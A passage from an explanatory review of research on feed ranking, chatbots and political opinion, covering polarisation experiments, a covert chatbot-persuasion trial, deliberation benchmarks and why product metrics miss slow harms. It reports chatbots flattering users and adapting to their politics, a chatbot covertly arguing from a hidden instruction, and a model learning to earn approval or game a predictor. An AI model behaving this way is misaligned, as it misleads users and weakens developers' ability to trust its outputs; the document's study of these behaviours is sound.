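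The result is also statistically fragile. The team had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and even if none had really changed, there was about a 40% chance that at least one would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The result is more credible because all five systems moved polarisation in the same direction and the effect was close in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found. Only two systems had a clear effect on their own: the one that added news, and the one that promoted constructive posts while demoting outrage.

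With the new systems, daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. Perhaps X's formula, which predicts immediate reactions to single posts, was not the best way to keep people on the site. Participants reported a slightly worse experience overall, mainly with the systems that added news or challenged stereotypes. The system that demoted outrage reduced polarisation without clearly worsening their experience.

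### The 2020 election studies

Several large experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election produced contrasting results. In one, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for about three months. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources didn't detectably change attitudes either.

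Gauthier and colleagues offer one explanation, based on an experiment with 4,965 American X users in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned people to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks, and analysed the results separately by which feed people had used before. Among those who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

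People who switched to the ranked feed also started following more conservative activists. Anyone who later switched back would still see those activists' posts, because a chronological feed shows posts from everyone a person follows. Ranking can therefore continue to shape a feed after a company turns it off, and the 2020 studies tested only the effect of turning it off. This explanation is uncertain because the minority who had chosen a chronological feed may react differently from other people.

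Lingering follows also explain only part of the puzzle. Turning X's ranking on changed opinions but had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, so lingering follows can't be why turning it off left party hostility unchanged. A shift to the right or left also isn't a harm in itself. The experiment can't show whether people met good arguments they had previously missed or heard more from activists and less from reporters.

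*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, by the organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues that the 2020 studies tested the wrong changes. A chronological feed doesn't select for civility, and showing people more posts from the other side may also show them more insults. This fits Piccardi's results, since removing hostile posts had an effect within a week. That quick effect also counts against the idea that the 2020 experiments were merely too short, although three months can't reveal what a decade of ranking does.

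Facebook also changed its system during the study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that temporary emergency measures after the election reduced misinformation in the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues were therefore partly comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. This is a serious problem for their conclusions about misinformation, but its effect on their results about attitudes is less clear.

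Every experiment on individual feeds has the more basic limitation that a participant's friends, favourite columnists and elected representatives still use the ordinary system. If that system rewards outrage, they may have learned to express more of it, and their posts will appear in a chronological feed too. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects for this reason, and because their extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Both reasons are plausible, but their trial didn't measure either effect.

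The true effect of ranking on polarisation may also be small. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that public debate exaggerates how much false and inflammatory content people see, how far algorithms are responsible, and how much social media contributes to polarisation. The new experiments don't refute this, since even systems designed to reduce hostility changed it by only a degree or two, and an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is hard to distinguish from zero in almost any study. The best reading of the evidence is that changing one person's feed for a few months has a small effect that depends on which posts disappear. The size of the effect on a whole society over many years is unknown.

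### What people think others find acceptable

Two people can loathe each other's parties and still argue carefully about a tax, so liking the other party more doesn't necessarily mean reasoning better with its supporters. The studies come closer to assessing public reasoning when they measure how accurately people see their fellow citizens, since someone who thinks all opponents are furious has little reason to try persuading them.

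In the Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users considered toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, at least within eight weeks.

Experiments with artificial feeds suggest that engagement ranking could change what people post. In four studies with 7,295 people, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that engagement ranking led participants to overestimate how common moral and emotional political posts were. Those who did so were more inclined to write such posts themselves. An alternative ranking that favoured posts with appeal across party lines reduced this kind of content, but people then underestimated how common some of it was, so a calmer feed can also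 mislead people if it hides anger that exists.

None of the five systems in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge clearly affected people's empathy for the other side or their knowledge of the news, even when up to 15% of the feed was news. These experiments also did not test whether participants could state an opponent's argument fairly or would change their minds when given good evidence. The claim that feeds have made public reasoning worse is therefore still largely untested.

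### Choosing posts and writing answers

A chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer can change their tone by retraining the model. A social media company that wants more civil disagreement has to find it among existing posts, or reward it and wait for people to write more of it.

Feeds and chatbots also favour different content because companies collect different signals from their users. A feed's formula can count a furious reply as a success, so it may show people the opponents who annoy them most. Chatbot developers more often ask whether someone liked an answer, which favours agreement. Heavy users of a feed may end up judging the other side too harshly, while heavy users of a chatbot may become overconfident in their own case.

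Mistakes are easier to notice in a feed than in a conversation with a chatbot. When a popular post contains a false claim, opponents and journalists can see it and reply. A chatbot makes its claim to one person in private, where nobody else is likely to object. Unlike a ranking system, it can also answer the particular reason a person gives for a belief, whether with flattery or with a good counterargument.

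## Chatbots and political opinion: an eight-week field experiment

Because a chatbot talks to each person in private, its maker could try to change users' politics without telling them. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. That was easy to notice, but users might miss a subtler bias. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how far a chatbot could shift people's opinions by covertly arguing with them.

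### How the experiment worked

The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, in August and September 2026, and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

In the stealth group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only after a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty had come up. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 people also used it without the instruction, but in the final survey they had one conversation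 with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income. The other two groups chatted about autumn instead.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits easily into conversations about work and money. They asked people how far they agreed, on five-point scales, that the government should provide a basic income, that it should pay every adult about $1,500 a month, and that everyone should have enough to live on. They combined the answers into an index that rose if a person moved towards the side the chatbot argued for. They also asked the first question every week.

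### Basic income rarely came up

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggestions for what to discuss. This raised the share to 60% by the end, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Some of these mentions were so hedged that only 44% of the group ever saw the chatbot clearly argue its assigned side.

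### Eight weeks against one conversation

| Change towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion index, in standard deviations | 0.034 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The effect of stealth on the index is barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in support for the payment could easily be due to chance. The weekly survey estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear sign of growth.

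Lack of exposure explains only part of this. Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the chatbot argue its side. If the arguments affected only people who heard them, the effect on those people was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. And people whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark about basic income is probably a weak argument, even when repeated often.

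Timing also makes the gap look larger. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but someone in the stealth group might have last heard an argument weeks earlier. In the stealth group, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument within a day of the final survey, compared with 0.06 among those with an opening in the past week. In an earlier test on the same service, a chatbot that praised social media shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first, but the effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 by the final survey. The effect of the open conversation may also have faded, but the team cancelled the follow-up survey that would have measured this.

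### What the experiment counts against

These results are good evidence that a company could not quietly move opinion far on an issue of its choice through ordinary chatbot use. The researchers picked an issue on which opinion should have been easy to move, paid people to keep talking and added prompts about the economy, yet found almost no effect. Most people also give chatbots few chances to influence their politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting.

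A company could try harder to sway users, for example by training the model to persuade or steering it towards biased sources, but users might notice. People found even this restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

The experiment provides much less evidence about engagement optimisation, which encourages a chatbot to agree with people, because the chatbot here did the opposite. All three groups also used a chatbot throughout, so comparing them would not reveal whether ordinary chatbots push everyone's opinions in some direction. The researchers also did not test whether participants became worse at weighing evidence, or what happens when friends or colleagues all consult the same model. Researchers have three rival expectations about such effects.

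### Do chatbots harden the views people already hold?

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, argue that an agreeable chatbot with a long memory could make people's beliefs steadily harder to revise. For this to become a problem for society, they say, chatbots must replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, memory features must be widespread, and companies must care more about keeping users than correcting them.

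There is fairly strong evidence that chatbots adapt their politics to the user. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to pose as users with various political outlooks and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. Although the simulated users never stated their ideology, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. But simulated users can't show whether real people become more entrenched. The best evidence that they do comes from the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which a single chat with a flattering chatbot made people's political views slightly more extreme.

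In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, by enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their side. The change was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed the clearest signs of AI assistance. Comments that were probably AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered. This softened disagreements between the two sides but strengthened agreement within each side even more.

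Comments also became less toxic and hostile, even those that people seem to have written themselves. Engagement ranking has the opposite effect on feeds. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's tone, but stricter moderation could have done the same. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so the study had no comparable group without access. The researchers also judged each comment's politics by comparing its wording with speeches in Congress. If ChatGPT makes people write more like politicians, their comments could look more partisan without any change in their opinions.

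### Do a few models make everyone argue alike?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also expect reliance on a few similar models to narrow the range of arguments in public debate. This could happen even as opinions harden. For example, supporters and opponents of rent control could each grow more certain while everyone on the same side uses the same three arguments.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays by people, from 195 debates in *The New York Times*, with essays on the same questions by five language models. A main argument counted as unique if no other essay in its group made substantially the same one. Of the human arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Only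 two of the nine human writers argued that. Others wrote about religious purification or about how standards differ between cultures.

The essays were more varied when Kim and colleagues told each model to make them as different as possible, with between 45% and 82% of a model's main arguments being unique. But each model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those made by just one person.

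The newspaper invited its writers, presumably to get a range of views, so ordinary citizens might repeat each other much more than these writers did. People who use a chatbot to draft an essay can also add their own ideas. The result therefore shows what models produce, and public debate would narrow only if many people accepted it. Wide acceptance may be more likely because, as Kim and colleagues found, human-preference evaluators favoured both the common arguments and the models' essays.

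A model's suggestions can shift people's opinions. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026), published in *Science Advances*, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions, and participants' attitudes moved towards the position they favoured. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, this happened even to people who ignored the suggestions. If popular models all leaned the same way, many people's opinions might shift in the same direction. But *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments while Gemini gave both left- and right-leaning ones.

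### Do chatbots draw people towards experts and the middle?

The writer Dan Williams expects chatbots to undo some of what social media has done. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him calling them "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts. In a March 2026 *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch supports this view with a simulation based on a large survey of Americans' political views. All the chatbots he tested nudged simulated users away from the most extreme positions.

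Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objects that Burn-Murdoch assumed how much people would be persuaded. According to Rosen-Birch, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as 80% their original position and 20% the chatbot's answer. A user at 90 on a 100-point scale who gets an answer at 50 therefore ends up at 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82. This formula makes anyone who gets a more moderate answer become more moderate, so the simulation is useful evidence about what chatbots say but not about how people respond. Rosen-Birch adds that the study Burn-Murdoch cited for the weights had tested chatbots instructed to persuade.

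Experiments with real people provide better support. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which talking to an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2025 that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet, but no more so. Participants in such experiments have to discuss the topic they are given, but a committed conspiracy theorist at home may never ask a chatbot for the other side.

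### DeliberationBench: comparing chatbots with citizens' discussions

It isn't obvious what a good influence on someone's politics would look like, since a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would fail people who had their facts wrong. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging chatbots by whether they move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll. In these polls, a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. People who disagree about tax can still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

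The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either travel or a group of these proposals with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of participants said they had changed their views.

On average, opinions moved in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, both on the proposals about American politics (*p* = 0.02) and on those about how chatbots should behave (*p* = 0.01). This was not the case among people who had talked about travel. The six chatbots had very similar effects, which is reassuring if the worry is one unusually biased model, but also means that people could not escape a shared bias by switching to another.

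However, the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. On the political proposals, the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the deliberative polls, but it did not clearly change after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion widened by about 0.1 points, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Average opinion can move in a good direction while individual opinions grow further apart. If two people at 4 and 6 move to 4.5 and 7.5, their average rises from 5 to 6, but the gap between them grows from 2 to 3.

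Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference from the polls, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that people become more moderate when they have to justify themselves to a fellow citizen who disagrees, which a private chat doesn't require.

The benchmark has other limits. It compares how opinions changed but doesn't show what in the conversations changed them. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* acknowledges that a chatbot could move people the right way with faulty or one-sided arguments, and therefore recommends using the benchmark alongside other tests and not as a training target. A different sample of citizens might also have reached different conclusions. The researchers left out subjects such as immigration, where the facts had changed since the polls, so the results may not hold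 for some of the most divisive issues.

### Could AI improve public debate?

Deliberative polls seem to work, but they are expensive and usually involve a few hundred people at most. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI could offer something similar to many thousands. A language model could prompt people to reflect before they post, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate many discussions at once. Each extra participant would require only a little computing power.

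Some online platforms already use parts of this approach. On Pol.is, people vote on short statements, and software maps where groups agree and differ. This rewards statements that appeal to several groups. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help citizens express and understand arguments but let them reach their own conclusions. They also want developers to judge such systems by the quality of discussion rather than by engagement, because users may prefer being validated to being challenged.

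In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that took on a partisan identity. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations, either by disagreeing with them as a member of their own party or by agreeing with them as an opponent. But real opponents may agree less often than the chatbot did, so people could come away with too favourable a view of them.

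Homogenisation is a problem for these proposals too. Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views. If a model summarising 10,000 comments drops the arguments that only a few people made, it may lose the ones that Kim and colleagues found models least likely to produce.

*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, questions the focus on deliberation and argues that researchers should study how AI affects lasting democratic publics and the ways they shape collective behaviour. Most political argument takes place without an appointed moderator, in parties, unions, churches and families, though a well-run online assembly might help a city decide on a new tram line.

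## Why product metrics miss these effects

When OpenAI launched the flattering HH version of ChatGPT, it had good evidence that people liked the model and came back more often. Companies that rank feeds also know what people click on and how long they stay. But these figures don't measure whether somebody apologised to a brother or gave an opponent a fair hearing. Product metrics can miss such effects for several reasons, which need different remedies. For example, a longer test can show that users come to like a chatbot less over time, but it won't detect harm to a user's sister unless somebody asks her.

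### Nobody records the outcome

Companies collect clicks, ratings and return visits automatically. To find out whether users feel closer to their friends, they have to ask, and most people don't answer surveys. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) says that surveys usually yield orders of magnitude less data than watching what users do. Many surveys also ask only about the session that has just ended, when a user who was told she was right probably feels pleased.

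A large company has more than enough users to detect small effects. Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. To compare two groups' averages, they then need about this many people in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

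*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial in which the effect on where people turned for advice was *d* = 0.19. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 435 people per group, somewhat more than the 340 or so in the trial. The effect of stealth persuasion was 0.034, which would take about 13,600 people per group to detect. Velez and colleagues had only 2,566 people in total for that comparison. But their estimate was more than twice as precise as a simple comparison of final answers would have been, probably because they also knew people's earlier opinions. With that precision, about 2,800 per group would be enough.

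If a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, a company can put 1% of them, or 7 million people, in each group of an experiment. Even if only one in a hundred answered a question about their friendships, the company would have 70,000 answers per group and could detect an effect of 0.015 standard deviations. Bias would still be a problem, because a bigger sample doesn't remove it. If people who have drifted away from their friends are less likely to answer, the survey will understate the harm.

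### Tests end too soon

Companion-like chatbots lost most of their advantage in engagement over four weeks, and harm to friendships could take much longer than that to appear.

A product may disappear before a long study of it produces results. The three-week trial took place between January and April 2026 and used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in the middle of that period.

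Frequent updates can also hide a gradual change. Suppose a company releases ten updates in a year, and each makes users 0.02 standard deviations less satisfied with their friends. If the company tests each update only against the version before it, each test will need about 39,000 survey answers per group to detect the difference. By the end of the year, satisfaction will have fallen by 0.2 standard deviations, but no test will have compared the latest version with the one users had at the start.

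### The harm falls on someone else

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) classifies emotional harms from AI by how long they take to develop and whom they affect. It argues that safety checks on single answers miss harms that build up over many conversations, and that checks on the user alone miss harms to friends and relatives.

The paper is a conceptual taxonomy and doesn't measure how common such harms are. Its evidence of harm to third parties comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which recorded only the user's side. But its point about measurement also applies to benefits. If a chatbot persuades a man to apologise to his brother, the brother's relief won't appear in the chatbot's ratings.

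Third parties can also distort an A/B test if they use the same product. Suppose a new, more flattering version persuades a woman not to apologise to her sister, who is in the control group. The sister becomes less happy, which lowers the control group's average and makes the new version look better by comparison.

### Approval and harm rise together

Product metrics are most misleading when the feature that causes harm also makes people like the product. In Anthropic's data, conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or actions had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. Kleinberg and colleagues explain mathematically how time spent can mislead in a similar way, even if a company sincerely wants to make its users happy.

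In the model, a user with a reflective self and an impulsive self looks at posts one at a time. While she still wants more, each post gives her reflective self an average benefit of *v*. After each post, the probability that she still wants more is *q*. Looking at each post also means giving up whatever she would otherwise be doing, which is worth *W* to her.

The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability *p*, a post hooks it, and she moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness", as with crisps that people keep eating after they have had enough. On average, each visit works out as follows:

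Posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts she wants to see and the second covers those she sees after she has had enough. If she expects the net benefit to be negative, her reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. She then wants an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 posts per visit, and each leaves her 1 unit better off. The table shows what happens as the company makes its posts harder to stop reading without making them any better.

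| Chance that a post hooks her (*p*) | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 83% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A user may spend twice as long on an app while her benefit from it falls to nothing, and then abruptly quit. A company that sees only her behaviour would think she was enjoying the app more and more until the day she deleted it.

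### When engagement is a good guide

Suppose instead that the company improves its posts so that they hold her interest for longer, raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.9 while *p* stays at zero. She again views 10 posts, but her net benefit is now 10. The company can't tell this improvement from the version that left her with no net benefit if it looks only at the length of her visits.

Moreishness is one of two ways engagement can mislead in this model. The other is content that takes longer to satisfy people but is worth less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where a short one would do. If *q* rises to 0.9 but *v* falls to 1.2, the user views 10 posts for a net benefit of only 2. A chatbot that spread a simple answer over several messages would have much the same effect.

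Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, suppose the best possible version gives a user the 5 posts and 5 units of benefit in the table's first row. If no version hooks her more than 10% of the time, and the average value of a post is always between 1.95 and 2.05, then the version with the longest visits gives her at most about 0.7 units less benefit than the best one.

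A company can learn more from how many people visit than from how long they stay. Suppose half the users are like the woman in the example, while the other half have less to do elsewhere, so that *W* = 0.5. Raising *p* from zero to 90% drives the first half away. The others stay and view 14 posts instead of 5, but their net benefit falls from 7.5 to 3. All the original users are worse off, but their average time rises from 5 posts to 7, so only the drop in visitors reveals the problem.

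This supports OpenAI's decision to judge ChatGPT by return visits rather than time spent. But the model assumes that the reflective self knows what she is getting. Someone who leaves a conversation wrongly convinced that her sister was to blame may be satisfied even on reflection, and may return. Return visits can therefore help show whether people regret using a product, but they are a poor way to detect whether it has misled people into being satisfied.

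### Users affect one another

An A/B test is reliable only if the version one person gets doesn't affect people in the other group, and on social media it often does. Suppose a new ranking system makes users 1 point more hostile through their own feeds, and would add another 3 points through other people's angrier posts if everyone had it. In a test that gives the system to half the users, both groups see some of those angrier posts and become about 1.5 points more hostile. Hostility then rises by about 2.5 points among users with the new system and 1.5 in the control group. The test shows a difference of 1 point, but launching the system to everyone would raise hostility by 4 points.

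Effects between users can even reverse an assessment of a product. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students had reason to answer honestly because their answers could determine whether they were paid to deactivate their accounts. The researchers also asked about a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at a university if two-thirds of its students signed up.

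| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| Leaving after other participants had been offered money to leave | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| All participants leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These are averages, and only 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave. The average TikTok user would be $24 better off if nobody on campus had the app, but if she left alone, she would be $55 worse off than she is now. So she and her friends stay. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap. Unlike the user in the two-selves model, she can be trapped without any lapse of self-control.

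A trial that took TikTok away from a few randomly chosen students would suggest that the app was worth $55 to each of them. A trial that took it away from the whole campus would suggest that it had negative value. Both results would be correct, because the first trial measures the value of having TikTok when everybody else has it, while the second measures the value of the whole campus having it.

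*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, reports that fear of missing out was the main reason people gave for staying on a platform they wished their network could leave. About 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users gave this reason. The researchers also asked about map apps to check that students weren't simply hostile to technology, and only 5% wanted to live in a world without these apps.

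The exact prices are less certain than the general pattern. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to give up an app for a month may like it less than others do. Students also thought the campus-wide Instagram plan had only about a 45% chance of happening. When asked directly, just 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, compared with the 60% who would pay for a joint four-week break.

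It is unclear whether chatbots create similar traps. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT about her marriage isn't left out of what her friends are doing. But a student who would rather write her own essays might use a chatbot because her classmates do and she fears lower marks.

### Everyone is affected at once

Once a company launches the winning version to all its users, it no longer has a control group. It can compare users before and after the launch, but an election or the start of the school year may also have changed them. Researchers who study whole societies face the same problem, as in the study of political comments on Reddit.

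Keeping some people on an old version of a chatbot only partly solves this. They still read emails that colleagues wrote with the new version, and they may use a competitor's chatbot that is just as agreeable. If most chatbots become more flattering at the same time, comparing two of them will reveal little about flattery's overall effect on people.

### Training for the long run

Denton and colleagues call developers' narrow focus on users' immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They warn that simply switching to longer-term metrics may not help. Social media companies moved from clicks to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether people kept using the product. Denton and colleagues argue that such metrics often fail to address addiction and weakened relationships, and can make them worse.

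Under a proposal called long-horizon alignment, developers would also train models on signals from whole conversations and from people's lives over days, months and years. They would use evidence from long-term studies to set training objectives, design tests and choose data. They would have to weigh immediate benefits against later harms, and state whose welfare they were pursuing, over what period and by whose values. For instance, a reassuring reply might score well for comfort but lose points if studies had found that such replies made people worse at handling conflict.

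This is still a research agenda. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that diary studies and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale, and that a change in someone's life is hard to trace to one trait of a chatbot. The evidence also tends to arrive after developers have finished training the model. A developer could train a second model to predict long-term effects from a single conversation, but would need reliable data on those effects to train it. The main model might also learn to score well with the predictor without doing people any good, much as HH learned to earn thumbs-up clicks.

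### Do people leave products that harm them?

A company could reply that its customers judge their own lives better than its researchers can, and that people will eventually leave a product that makes them miserable. Someone who renews a monthly subscription for a year has had many chances to reconsider.

The stealth persuasion experiment gives this argument some support. People whose chatbot covertly argued with them were 0.113 standard deviations less willing to keep using it and 0.113 less willing to recommend it. But their use didn't clearly fall. They sent an average of 4 fewer messages each (95% confidence interval 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more). Participants were paid to keep chatting, so many who would otherwise have left may have stayed.

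Competition should work best against harms that users notice and dislike. When Velez and colleagues had an open-source preference model score replies to the same messages, openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations lower than stealthy ones. A company that trained its model on such scores would therefore discourage open persuasion more than stealthy persuasion. Flattery is even harder for competition to correct, because many people prefer it. In a collective trap, people may keep using a product that they would pay to be rid of.

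There is also a moral objection that adults are entitled to choose comfort over candour, and that a company imposes its own idea of a good life when it trains its chatbot to give them what is "good for them". Denton and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism, since ideas of well-being differ between people and cultures, and they reject any single fixed definition of long-term welfare.

The objection that intervening is paternalistic applies to some harms more than others. A company that protects a user's sister from an unfair verdict isn't being paternalistic towards the user, because the sister never agreed to accept the harm. Helping people stop scrolling when they want to stop doesn't override their values, and neither does asking whether they would rather leave a platform together. The objection is strongest for someone who knows that a chatbot flatters them, enjoys it and treats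 other people no worse as a result. Making the chatbot franker for that person's own good would override a considered choice, but offering a franker setting would not.

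## How slow and collective effects could be measured

Companies have enough users to detect small effects but rarely ask about anything outside the product. Academic researchers ask about friendships and beliefs, but most of their trials last a month or less. Several methods could narrow this gap, though each would miss some effects.

| Method | What it can detect | Period | Main cost | Blind spot |
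|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with neutral and no-AI groups | Effects of flattery, and of using a chatbot at all | Weeks to a year | Thousands of paid participants | People who agree to avoid AI may use it anyway |
| Dose-response trial | How much warmth or agreement it takes to change people | Weeks to months | A separate group for each dose | Doses between those tested |
| Company holdout | Gradual effects of a product change | Months to years | Maintaining two versions | Changes that reach both groups |
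| Deactivation experiment | Effects of giving up chatbots | Days to weeks | Paying people to abstain | Effects that take longer to reverse |
| Diaries and repeated short surveys | What people do and whom they ask | Days to weeks, repeatable | Participants' time | Causes, unless combined with an experiment |
| Reports from friends and partners | Harm or benefit to other people | Months to years | Recruiting a second person for each user | Friends who have drifted away and don't reply |
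| Whole-conversation tests | When a chatbot starts to take sides or confirm a false belief | One simulated conversation | Computing and human checks | What the user does next |
| Flourishing questionnaires | Changes in several parts of life | Months to years | Little per person | Causes, unless combined with an experiment |
| Staggered roll-out | Effects on whole communities | Months to years | Dozens or hundreds of communities | Effects that cross community borders |

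### What people would do without a chatbot

Tappin objects that the effect of a flattering chatbot depends on what people would otherwise have done, so he wants researchers to find out what chatbots replace. Social media researchers already have tools for this, including online activity logs, time-use diaries, short surveys that people answer during the day, and experiments in which people give up the product.

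Logs can cover many people. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes a study by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen of AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates in response to searches. They found that the summaries cut clicks to publishers' sites by 40% without measurably improving how people rated the search results. But a log can't show that someone asked ChatGPT about a quarrel instead of ringing a friend.

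Diaries can show what chatbot conversations replace, especially if researchers randomly assign some of the diarists to give up chatbots. Each person notes whom they consult first about each personal problem. In an invented example, people with chatbots take 30 of every 100 problems to the chatbot and 40 to friends or relatives, and keep 30 to themselves. People without chatbots take 55 to friends or relatives and keep 45 to themselves. Half of the 30 chatbot conversations therefore replace a talk with a friend or relative, and the other half are about problems people would otherwise have kept to themselves. A longer trial could then compare the effects of consulting a chatbot with those of talking to someone close and of telling no one.

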